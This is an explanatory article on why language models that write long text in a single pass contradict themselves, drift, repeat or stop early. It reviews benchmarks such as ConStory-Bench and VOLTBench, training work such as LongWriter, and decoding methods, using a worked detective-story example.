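# Why language models that write in a single pass lose coherence in long text

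## What single-pass generation is and what long text asks of it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. To generate text, software adds one small predicted piece to the end of the existing text and runs the network again, repeating this until the text is finished. Chat assistants and programs that produce essays, reports and stories work this way. The process doesn't change earlier text as it runs, and in its simplest form it includes no planning beforehand or revision afterward.

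Single-pass generation works very well for a paragraph or a page. A novel or a legal argument is harder because its parts depend on one another across tens of thousands of words. A common complaint about machine-written fiction is that it reads smoothly from line to line but the plot stops making sense. It is harder than it looks to tell how much of this problem comes from the procedure itself, partly because people use "it just predicts the next word" to mean several different things.

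### Tokens, probabilities and the loop

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly match whole words because English makes up so much of the training text, but a twelve-word German title in the book takes 27 tokens. The textbook gives a toy example limited to four tokens, in which the model assigns probabilities of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that" after the words "So long and thanks for".

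A decoding method then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is the best choice for that step but may look poor in hindsight. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software can adjust these probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" rises to 0.95, and at 10 the four tokens are almost equally likely. Temperature changes how random each choice is, but it adds no information about where the text is going.

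Suppose the draw gives "all". The software appends it, and the network produces a fresh set of probabilities, now with 0.77 on "the". The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication, carried through a whole text of n tokens, gives the chain rule of probability:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here x is the whole text and x_t is its t-th token. The rule holds for any joint distribution, as Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate*. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, present a consequence of this as a defence of the method: for any distribution of texts, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly. Writing from left to right therefore does not, by itself, rule out any text, including a well-plotted detective novel. A perfect predictor of such novels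 would give each possible first word a probability equal to the sum of the probabilities of all the complete novels that begin with it.

Real models only approximate those probabilities. Developers train them on human text by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11. When the model writes, it predicts each token from the tokens it has already written instead of true ones.

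The loop ends when the model generates a special halt token or when the text reaches the maximum input length, called the context window. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) sets out both conditions formally. Context windows now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, enough for an ordinary novel. So if chapter twenty contradicts chapter two, chapter two was probably still in the input, and the model failed to use it.

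The model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text so far and internal values that the text determines. If someone stops it at page ten of a mystery and restarts it from the same text with new random draws, the story may end with a different culprit. A novelist, by contrast, can choose the murderer privately and remember that choice while writing the rest.

### What counts as a single pass

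In single-pass generation, a model writes the final text once, in order, without writing a plan first or revising afterward. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Embers of Autoregression* that the models of that time produced one word after another, were not explicitly trained to plan far ahead, and could not change a word after producing it.

In one example puzzle, a pen and a pencil cost 2.50 dollars together, and the pen costs 2 dollars less than the pencil. When prompted to give the answer before the explanation, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, gave the pen's price as 1.25 dollars. Its explanation then correctly gave the pencil's price as 2.25 dollars, but ended by stating that 2.25 minus 2 is 1.25. When prompted to explain first, the model gave the correct price for the pen, 0.25 dollars. The puzzle was the same both times, but the second time the model had already written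 the explanation when it produced the answer.

Reasoning models write working notes before the answer, and developers now train models to do so by default. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) applies this to long writing by prompting the model to brainstorm, outline and review inside one marked block, then put the finished piece in a second. The model generates the notes one token at a time, just as it generates the piece, but they are already in the context window when it chooses the first word of the piece. In a single pass, the context window holds only the request at that point. Much of what people get from chat assistants today is therefore not strictly single-pass writing, and findings about older models that wrote without notes may not apply to it.

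In a multi-step system, ordinary software calls the model several times, perhaps once for an outline and then once per section, and passes the results along. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) compares several such systems, some of which make four or five calls, with a baseline that outputs the long text directly in one. A text counts as single-pass only if no written plan exists before it, so the number of calls is not enough to classify a system. One variant in Song's comparison makes a single call, but its prompt tells the model to think step by step, so that call can contain a plan. If the user pastes a detailed outline into the prompt, the result is also not single-pass, even though the model ran only once.

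Editing lets the model change an early sentence in light of a later one, which an outline alone does not allow. In the self-refinement loop that Song includes, the model generates a draft, writes feedback on it and revises. Working systems often combine outlining and editing. *GEIS* (2026), a system for long articles, has stages named Request, Plan, Draft, Audit, Refine and Deliver. The paper criticizes the single pass because it has "no explicit mid-course quality gate", meaning that nothing checks the text until all of it exists.

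### A mystery with three threads

A text is coherent when its parts fit together, both locally and globally. Local coherence comes from links between neighbouring sentences and from keeping to the same people and topic. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate these links in a 2025 draft chapter of their textbook. "Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul. She had to attend a conference" is coherent because the second sentence gives the reason for the first, whereas the sentences in "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach" have no obvious connection. Global coherence comes from the structure of the whole text, such as a story's plotline or an essay's claim and supporting premises, and a text can have very little of it even when its neighbouring sentences are well connected.

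In a detective story of 80,000 words, Edmund Vane lies dead in his locked study. The only spare key, which always hung in the pantry, is missing. His nephew Tom's alibi is that he was at a theatre in town, and Ruth, the housekeeper, says she let him in just after midnight. In fact Ruth and Tom are secretly married. She took the key for him and is lying about the time. Each of these is a thread, a line of plot that the text must return to and resolve. The threads are also connected, since the marriage explains the false alibi and the false alibi hides the use of the key.

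| Thread | To remember throughout | To decide early | To resolve late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key | There is one spare, it hung in the pantry, and it was gone before the murder | Who took it, and for whom | The key turns up and explains the locked door |
| Alibi | Tom's account of the evening, Ruth's "just after midnight", and who has heard each | That it is false, and which detail will give it away | The detail surfaces and the alibi breaks |
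| Secret marriage | Who knows of it (only two people) and what everyone else believes | That it exists, before Ruth's first line | The revelation, which changes what her testimony meant |

*Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) usefully divides such threads into three parts. A foreshadow is an odd event that the story needs to explain later, a trigger is the condition that makes the explanation timely, and the payoff is the explanation itself. The paper's example is the boot that vanishes from a hotel room in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The trigger is the discovery that there is a hound and that the villain, Stapleton, needs a scent for it to follow. The payoff is that he stole the boot to train it. The trigger matters because an explanation can come too early or not at all. If the marriage certificate turns up in chapter two, the mystery ends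 too soon, and if it never turns up, Ruth's lie has no reason behind it.

Elkins (2026) argues in *The AI-Fiction Paradox* that events in such a plot should also surprise readers as they happen but seem inevitable in hindsight, and that later developments should change what earlier details mean. Ruth's answer about midnight first reads as a servant being helpful, but after the revelation it reads as a wife protecting her husband. The same sentence has to work for both readings, and in a single pass the model writes it long before it writes the revelation.

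In this story, the ways long generated text goes wrong are easy to tell apart. A contradiction is a passage that conflicts with something established earlier, such as a second spare key hanging by the front door in chapter twelve. A model writing in a single pass cannot go back and delete that key. It can only add text to explain it, for instance by having someone confess to cutting a copy, which sometimes improves the plot. Drift is more gradual. No two sentences conflict, but the dry detective story turns into a romance, or all the characters start to talk like Ruth.

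An abandoned thread is one that the text opens and never resolves, as when the inspector makes an arrest on other grounds and nobody mentions the key again. Repetition occurs when, for example, the inspector questions Tom about the theatre three times and learns the same thing each time. In a premature ending, the text stops before anyone has disproved the alibi, perhaps on a line that sounds like an ending. This can happen because the model stops by generating a token that has some probability at every step, and the end of any chapter looks a little like the end of a book.

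### What a fluent next sentence can satisfy

In chapter three, the inspector asks Ruth when Tom came home. One possible continuation is: "Just after midnight, sir," she said, and went back to the spoons. Another is: "I couldn't tell you, sir. I was asleep by ten." Both are grammatical, plausible in voice, and on topic, so they are equally good by any local standard. But the second removes the only witness to the alibi and most of the reason for the marriage to be in the book. Unless earlier chapters have hinted at Ruth's lie, nothing in the text so far favours one over the other.

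A fluent sentence can be grammatical, keep the right voice and be relevant to the text just before it. It can also be consistent with facts stated much earlier. For example, chapter one states that there is only one spare key, and that passage is still in the context window. A later sentence will be consistent with it if the model uses that passage from many thousands of tokens back, which is harder than getting the grammar right.

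When a model makes an early decision, the information it needs may not be in the text yet. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory. The writer has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict, even though the reader meets the conflict first. Likewise, the writer has to decide about the marriage before Ruth speaks. A sentence written without that decision may still fit what comes later, either by luck or because the model has computed something about the ending that it has not written down.

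Late resolutions are even harder to get right, because a sentence can leave a question open without being wrong. The missing key may go unexplained for 70,000 words, and nearly every sentence in that stretch can properly ignore it. If the book then ends without an explanation, an editor can't point to one line as the mistake, as they could with a contradiction. A checker who reads one passage at a time will also tend to miss the omission.

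Researchers have proposed several explanations for these failures. Small errors may compound, or the model's own output may lead it away from the kind of text it was trained on. The model may also lack information about the ending when it writes the opening, or have too much to handle at once, as human writers sometimes do. These explanations need separate tests because they predict different results. If the model lacks a plan, an outline should help even with all three threads in play, whereas if it is overloaded, dropping the secret marriage should help even without an outline. More than one explanation may hold, and the second spare key in chapter twelve may have a different cause from the marriage that nobody ever reveals.

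## Contradictions in long generated stories

Contradictions are the easiest failures to count in a long story, because a checker can quote the two passages that conflict. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a large count and introduces ConStory-Bench, a benchmark, or standard set of tasks for comparing models.

### How ConStory-Bench counts errors

Li and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini model to turn stories from seven public collections into 2,000 prompts, each for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Of these, 751 give only a minimal setup, 432 supply an opening to continue, 422 provide a short plot outline to expand, and 395 provide a beginning and an ending to connect. One prompt is for a story about a pizza shop manager in rural Alaska who runs into a bull moose on a late delivery.

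The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes. The examples here come from the mystery about Edmund Vane.

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | Conflicting dates; conflicting durations; a person in two places at once; effects without causes; broken causal logic; abandoned plot elements | The murder happens on a Friday in chapter two and on a Sunday in chapter nine |
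| Characterization | Conflicting memories; knowledge a character could not have; fluctuating skills; forgotten abilities | The inspector has no memory of questioning Ruth |
| World-building and setting | Broken rules of the world; broken social norms; conflicting geography | The study moves from the ground floor to the attic |
| Factual detail | Mismatched appearances; confused names; mismatched quantities | One spare key becomes two |
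| Narrative and style | Confused perspective; inconsistent tone; shifts in style | The narration slips from "he" to "I" |

The checker also runs on o4-mini. For each category, it searches the story for passages likely to conflict, compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction, it records both quotations, their positions in the text and a reason.

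Li and colleagues then divide the number of errors by the number of words and scale the result to 10,000 words:

$$\text{error density} = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{words} / 10{,}000}$$

A 5,000-word story with one error has a density of 2, and so does a 10,000-word story with two. A model's score is its average density over all its stories.

### Error counts and error rates

| Model or system | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words | Errors per story |
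|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| SuperWriter | 0.674 | 6,036 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 |

These models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them. The leaderboard on Li and colleagues' project page dates from March 2026. The Gemini row is uncertain because a second table in the paper lists Gemini 2.5 Pro with a density of 0.302 at 5,091 words and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.305. The ranking is the same either way.

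GPT-5-Reasoning and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, or about one error in every eleven stories. But GPT-4o's stories were about a seventh as long, so its error rate per word was six times as high. To avoid favoring models that make few errors only because their stories are short, Li and colleagues also rank models by the number of words divided by one plus the number of errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro on this measure, despite its higher error rate, because it wrote much longer stories.

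Few of the systems in the table are strictly single-pass. Some are reasoning models, and SuperWriter and DOME generate text in multiple steps. These two did not beat the best models working in one call, but the systems don't all use the same underlying model, so the comparison can't show whether the extra steps helped.

Comparisons between some related models come closer to a fair test, but their results conflict. The "Thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had a density of 0.559, compared with 1.447 for the version without that label. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than the related DeepSeek-V3, at 3.419 compared with 2.422, though both wrote stories far shorter than requested. The models in each pair also differ in training, so notes may not explain either gap.

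A plot outline in the prompt did not reliably help either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.498 errors per 10,000 words when it expanded an outline and 0.670 when it started from a minimal setup. GPT-4o made more errors with an outline (0.912) than without one (0.776). Most models, though, had their highest error rates on the open-ended prompts.

### What linear growth means

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors increases roughly linearly with story length. The correlation was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, where 1 is a perfect straight line, and a weaker 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

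If the number of errors rises in a straight line with a story's length, the error rate is constant and the writing is not getting worse. A model that makes one error every 5,000 words will make two in a 10,000-word story and four in a 20,000-word story, with no more in the second half than in the first. A human novelist who slips once every hundred pages also makes more mistakes in a longer book. In a story that deteriorates, the second half would contain more new errors than the first, so the count would curve upward.

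A constant rate still causes trouble at book length. Suppose the rates in the table held for a book of 100,000 words, which is about ten times as long as the stories in the test. If r is the number of errors per 10,000 words, the expected number is 10r. If errors also occur independently of one another, the chance of a book with none is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = e^{-10r}$$

At GPT-5-Reasoning's rate of 0.113, a book would contain about 1.1 contradictions on average and have about a 32% chance of containing none. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 0.520, it would contain 5.2 on average and have about a 0.6% chance of containing none. These book-level figures are extrapolations, not measurements.

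The independence assumption is probably a little wrong. Li and colleagues found that stories with more errors of factual detail also tend to have more errors of characterization (a correlation of 0.304) and of setting (0.255). If errors cluster in some books, more of the other books are clean for the same average number of errors. The true chances of a clean book would then be somewhat higher than 32% and 0.6%.

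The assumption of a constant rate matters much more. Wan and Chen (2026) argue in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that the difficulty of staying consistent should grow faster than length, because every new passage has to fit everything before it. In the simplest version of this argument, every pair of statements in a book has the same small chance of conflicting. A book ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 would make 52 errors in 100,000 words, rather than the 5.2 expected at a constant rate.

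The linear growth in ConStory-Bench is evidence against that version, at least up to about 10,000 words. One likely reason is that most pairs of sentences are unrelated. A description of the weather in chapter nine can't contradict the number of spare keys. The risk of contradiction depends on how often the story returns to a fact, and a detective novel may mention the keys only a dozen times.

### Where the contradictions fall

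If single-pass stories lost coherence near the end, contradictions should be concentrated there. Li and colleagues recorded where each established fact and the passage contradicting it appear, as a percentage of the story's length. Their paper reports averages for seven of the subtypes. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Type of error | Fact | Contradiction | Average gap | Later passage of the pair |
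|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% | 51% |
| Rules of the world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% | 43% |
| Quantities | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% | 44% |
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% | 45% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 40% |
| Memories | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% | 43% |
| Narrative perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% | 15% |
| *Two random points* | *33%* | *67%* | *33%* | *67%* |

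Li and colleagues report averages that only weakly support their claim that contradictions mostly cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. Six of the seven averages are below 41%, and only the one for dates and times, at 48.9%, is well inside the range.

For geography, the average positions of the fact and the contradiction are 18.8 points apart, but the average gap between the two passages is 31 points, so the passage labelled as the contradiction must sometimes come before the one labelled as the fact. The average position of the later passage can be calculated from the table, because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. For every type except perspective, it is between 40% and 51%. This is closer to the range in the paper, though an average of 43% doesn't mean that errors cluster around 43%.

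If a model were equally likely to contradict itself at any point, the later of the two conflicting passages would fall, on average, halfway through the story (50%). If every pair of passages were equally likely to conflict, the average would be 67%, because the later of two random points lies, on average, two thirds of the way along. A collapse near the end would push the average higher still. Most of the observed figures are below 50%, so the data show no late collapse in stories of this length, and contradictions, if anything, come early.

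This evidence is limited because the checker may search the opening of a story more thoroughly than the end, and averages over thousands of stories can hide a small number that lose coherence.

GPT-5-Reasoning is the one clear exception to the pattern. Its contradictions about dates and times appeared 90.6% of the way through a story on average, while the facts they contradicted appeared at 48.4%. But these averages are based on few errors, since the model's error rate implies only about 43 across all six subtypes of the timeline category in 1,990 stories.

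In a story of 9,000 words, a gap of 25% is more than 2,000 words, so the original fact was still well within the context window when the model contradicted it. Slips in perspective have a gap of only 4.7%, or about 400 words. They look like local lapses, and in Li and colleagues' data they hardly correlate with the other kinds of error.

### Uncertainty at the point of error

Li and colleagues also checked whether models are less certain when they write a contradiction. They used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

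$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th candidate token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four has 2 bits. For Qwen3-30B, average entropy was 1.14 bits over whole stories and 1.28 bits in the passages with errors, which is 12% higher. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, it was 1.07 bits over whole stories and 1.28 bits in the passages with errors, which is 19% higher. The larger model's averages are equivalent to choosing among about 2.2 equally likely tokens over whole stories and about 2.4 in the passages with errors.

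This fits the idea that the model failed to use the earlier fact. If it had used the sentence about the single spare key, it should have given most of the probability to words consistent with one key. When it doesn't use that sentence, several continuations are about equally likely, and one of them adds a second key.

Li and colleagues go further and conclude that the model "does not err unknowingly". Their comparison is too weak to support this, because it sets passages with errors against whole stories. Contradictions usually involve names, dates and numbers, which are harder to predict than ordinary words even when correct. A better test would compare wrong dates with right dates. The differences are also small on average and come from two fairly small models, so a writing tool that flagged every uncertain passage might raise many false alarms.

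### How reliable the checker is

To test the checker, Li and colleagues generated 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate inconsistencies. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of the passages it flagged contained real errors. It did worst on inconsistencies in narrative and style, finding 35% of them.

Two professional web novelists did the same task and found far fewer errors. They caught 17% according to the paper's text, but the average in its table is 14%. They earned one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, so they can't have read very carefully. Still, they caught 24% of the characterization errors and only 7% of the errors in factual detail. Ordinary readers probably never notice many of the errors that ConStory-Bench counts.

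The checker flagged 622 passages in stories with 1,000 planted errors. If it misses natural errors at the same rate, the densities in the main table should be about 1.6 times as high. Claude Sonnet 4.5's density would rise from 0.520 to 0.84, and GPT-5-Reasoning's from 0.113 to 0.18. The chance that a 100,000-word book at GPT-5-Reasoning's rate has no errors would drop from 32% to about 16%.

Other problems inflate the count. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a mistake from an intended surprise. When a later chapter reveals that Ruth lied about midnight, a checker that looks for conflicting times could report a contradiction, even though the plot depends on the lie.

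One of the paper's sample errors looks like a false alarm of this kind. A narrator lives beneath the ruins of a "forgotten opera house" and later recalls a night when the same opera house was full of life. The checker flagged the two descriptions as inconsistent, but the second seems to describe an earlier time. In a much more convincing example, a man has blue eyes in one paragraph and emerald eyes a few paragraphs later.

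In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) found the same weakness with a different test. They took a fact from the first act of a short story, rewrote the later acts as if the fact were false, and attached them to the original first act. After people had confirmed the errors, the test had 414 stories averaging 731 words, half of them unaltered. Nine English students judged whether stories in a sample had a plot hole and were right 76% of the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also scored 76%.

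The students mostly overlooked details, while the models often took a character's bluff or pretended kindness for a plot hole, which is the mistake to expect with Ruth. The models also miscounted living characters and flagged magic in fairy tales as an error.

On longer stories, averaging 2,703 words, the best model was right only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Those models date from early 2025, and checkers have improved since. Wan and Chen planted explicit contradictions in much longer texts, and their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did not get worse at spotting them even when it had 100,000 words of earlier story to compare.

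### Human stories and newer models

ConStory-Bench gives no rates for human authors, so it can't show whether models contradict themselves more than people do. Sclar and colleagues offer a partial comparison. Their best detector flagged continuity errors in 14% of a set of original tales. When models retold those tales in a modern setting, it flagged errors in 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model.

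The detector also flagged summaries more often than the original stories. It flagged 31% of another set of fairy tales and at least 45% of the summaries, each about 1,000 words long, that models wrote of them. In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep until his brothers wake him, and then he chases the prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon went from sleeping to chasing the prince without explanation.

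Some of these reports are surely false alarms, which may be more common with retellings. For example, a talking horse in a modern city counts as an error if no character reacts, but some readers would accept it. Even so, the texts were all short, so contradictions can appear before a story reaches tens of thousands of words.

In September 2026, Wan and Chen gave two newer models 100 of the ConStory-Bench prompts and asked them to write 10,000-word stories in a single call. Both models ran in their default reasoning mode, so they could write notes before starting the story. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 9.3 errors per 10,000 words, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made 8.0.

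These rates are more than ten times those of the best 2025 models, but the newer models are not ten times worse. Wan and Chen used a stronger judge with different instructions and counted every contradiction. They say the released code for ConStory-Bench counts only how many of the 19 subtypes appear in a story, so three conflicting dates would count as one error. By that method, the two newer models score 6.2 and 5.4.

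Most of the remaining difference seems to come from the judge. Using the original checker, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured only 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words in *ConWriter*. Across models, they found that error density did not always rise between 3,000 and 12,000 words. Wan and Chen also showed that a judge can be very sensitive to its instructions. In a trial on 20 stories, they changed one thing about how they marked the text for the judge, and it reported nearly three times as many errors. About the same share of the reports were correct, and the share of confirmed errors that the judge found rose from 38% to 91%.

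The absolute numbers in ConStory-Bench are therefore probably much too low. At 8 errors per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word book would contain about 80 errors and have almost no chance of being error-free, rather than a 32% chance. Comparisons between models are safer if the same checker was used and the stories are of similar length.

### Stories longer than 10,000 words

Contradictions are harder to count in longer stories. When Wan and Chen gave a judge complete stories written by an early version of their own system, it reported 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. The number of contradictions per word therefore seems to fall by half as the story grows. Wan and Chen say this is because the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. The same problem may affect the straight line in ConStory-Bench to a lesser degree, since a checker that misses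 more contradictions in longer stories would hide a rising rate.

The evaluation counts only the contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, but the judge uses all the earlier text as evidence. The evaluated system writes one chapter at a time from a fixed outline and a running summary of the story.

| Length of story | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.7 |
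| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 9.4 |

*Errors per 10,000 words in the final part of the story.*

Most of the increase comes between 10,000 and 20,000 words, and part of it may be an effect of the method. In a 10,000-word story, the judged part includes the opening, which has no earlier text to contradict. A 100,000-word story has much more earlier text than a 20,000-word story, but the rate is only 8% higher for one model and 4% higher for the other. The argument about pairs predicts a far larger increase over this range.

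Wan and Chen got this result from a system that uses an outline and a summary, so a single pass of the same length might give a different result. They could not compare the two because single calls did not reliably reach the longer targets. Their figures do show that a long text need not become less consistent just because each new chapter has more text before it.

A long story can stay consistent while its later chapters follow their plans less closely, because a chapter can skip part of its plan without contradicting anything. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) measured how much of each chapter's plan a model carried out when it wrote whole books. The score fell from 65.4% for chapter two to 50.8% for the final chapter, with some chapters in between as low as 37.2%.

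## Stopping short, skipping parts and repeating

A story that stops early has fewer chances to contradict itself. GPT-4o made few errors per story on ConStory-Bench partly because its stories were far shorter than requested. At that length, the mystery about Edmund Vane might end before anyone doubted Tom's alibi, and a checker looking for conflicting passages would find nothing wrong.

A checker can find contradictions by reading the text alone, but it needs the user's request to tell whether the text is too short, is missing parts or repeats itself to fill space.

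### Asking for a hundred sections

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with a benchmark called VOLTBench. The model has to write between 5 and 500 sections, which may be chapters of a novel, days of a diary, floors of a skyscraper or functions in a Python library. The longest tasks require about 100,000 words. The prompts include an instruction not to stop until every section is finished.

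He and colleagues ran each prompt five times, because a model may write 3,000 words on one attempt and 300 on the next. If μ is the average length of the five outputs, σ is their standard deviation and L is the length requested, the two main measures are

$$\text{variation} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu} \qquad\qquad \text{length accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|\mu - L|}{L}$$

with length accuracy set to zero if it would be negative. The accuracy scores for the 100-section task imply a target of 20,000 words, or 200 per section. Every model fell far short of it.

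| Model | Average words | Variation | Average sections | Story quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 2 | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 10 | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 7 | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% | 4 | 93.3% |
| Mamba-7B | 1,291 | 55.5% | 41 | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% | 21 | 84.7% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 45 | 66.7% |

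Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest variation in the table because it stopped after two sections every time. He et al. call this kind of result "pseudo-stability". The quality scores also need caution because they come from an AI judge instructed to ignore length. The judge gave 88.7% to stories that were missing 98 of their 100 sections, and it gave the lowest score to the model that wrote the most.

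Across the benchmark, models failed about half the time when the prompt asked for up to 50 sections, and none completed a task with more than 50. Some stopped early and ended with a remark like "I hope these sections are helpful". Others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last one.

Most of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. It is more useful for working out why models stop short, because researchers could train and modify several of the smaller ones.

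### Attention before a collapse

He and colleagues suggest that a model stops early because the prompt has dropped out of its context window. This seems unlikely for a model that stops after 959 words, which would fill only a small part of the window.

Their measurements of attention are more informative. Attention is how the network weighs each earlier token when it computes the next one. He and colleagues measured how much attention, averaged over the network's layers, went to the words in the prompt that state the requirements. When a small model wrote a 40-day diary, attention to those words rose sharply at the start of each new entry and then fell again.

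In one run, Qwen2.5-3B's attention to the requirements peaked regularly for about 1,500 tokens, then dropped almost to zero, and the model generated repetitive text. In another, Qwen2.5-7B's attention to the requirements had an unusually large peak around token 750, just before the model skipped the middle of the diary it was writing and went to the final entry.

He et al. describe this evidence as correlational. Low attention to the requirements might cause a model to abandon the diary, but repetition might also cause the low attention, since a model that is already repeating itself makes little use of the instructions. To test whether attention is the cause, an experiment would have to change it directly and check whether the model continued the diary.

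### Training examples and the 2,000-word ceiling

In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None wrote much more than 2,000 words, although some could read more than 100,000 tokens.

Bai and colleagues suspected fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example requests and answers after its initial training on general text. To test this, they fine-tuned the model GLM-4-9B three times on the same collection of about 180,000 examples, each time removing all answers above a different length.

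| Longest answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The training data in the last two rows differ by only about 2% of the examples, or roughly 3,400 answers, yet the longest output doubled. All three models generated text the same way, one token at a time. One simple explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model when to produce the halt token, and a model that has never seen an answer longer than 1,000 words learns to produce it by then.

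Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words. They made these with GPT-4o, using software that prompted it for an outline and then for one paragraph at a time. After training on them, the models could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single call. On requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, the score for matching the requested length rose from 0 to 80.3 out of 100, compared with 5.6 for GPT-4o. The quality score on the same requests rose from 71.9 to 77.3.

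GPT-4o had needed a written plan and many calls to produce this kind of text, but the models in this experiment learned to produce it without a written plan. Training the model to write the plan first made little difference, with scores of 81.4 for length and 75.0 for quality. The old 2,000-word ceiling is therefore not good evidence against autoregressive generation.

Long training texts alone were not enough, however. Bai and colleagues also tried training on 6,000 long texts from general training data, with instructions that a model had written afterward to fit them. The length score stayed at 0. They attribute this to messy web pages and instructions unlike real requests, but they did not test these causes separately.

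It is also less clear whether the longer texts hold together. Bai and colleagues argue that they do, because other models found the later parts easier to predict, which they take as a sign that those parts draw on earlier ones. But repetition would also make the later parts easier to predict. LongWriter-8B, one of the models from this work, wrote 6,320 words on VOLTBench, and He and colleagues report many repeated tokens in its output.

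### Blocking the halt token

GLoBo, a method from He and colleagues, gets longer text from Qwen2.5-7B without any training. It sets the probability of the halt token to zero until the model reaches the last section. It also blocks sign-off phrases. When a section reaches its target length, the software waits for the end of a sentence or line and then raises the probability of the next section's title. If no such break comes within about 100 tokens, it raises the probability anyway.

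On the 100-section task, the average output rose to 15,651 words, with a variation of 14%. The paper describes this as a 148% improvement on the base model, but that figure matches the comparison with LongWriter-8B. The output was 35 times as long as the 445 words that Qwen2.5-7B wrote on its own.

The network's weights did not change and it still wrote from left to right in a single pass, so the model was already able to continue well past the point where it normally stopped. Its story quality score stayed at 86.7%, but a two-section fragment scored 88.7% with the same judge, so the score doesn't show that a hundred-section story resolves its plot threads.

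### Output limits in late 2026

Developers have since raised the maximum output length of their models. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report lists a limit of 8,000 tokens for the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models and 64,000 for Gemini 2.5. The limit in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) model card is also 64,000. AI Toolbox (2026), a software vendor, gives 65,536 as the default for the newer Gemini 4 models.

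Anthropic's *Models overview* lists an output limit of 128,000 tokens for all four of the company's latest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, up from 32,000 for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same limit. At AI Toolbox's rate of about 0.75 words per token, this is roughly 96,000 words, enough for the whole mystery about Edmund Vane. The actual number of words depends on how each model divides text into tokens, and working notes typically count toward the same limit.

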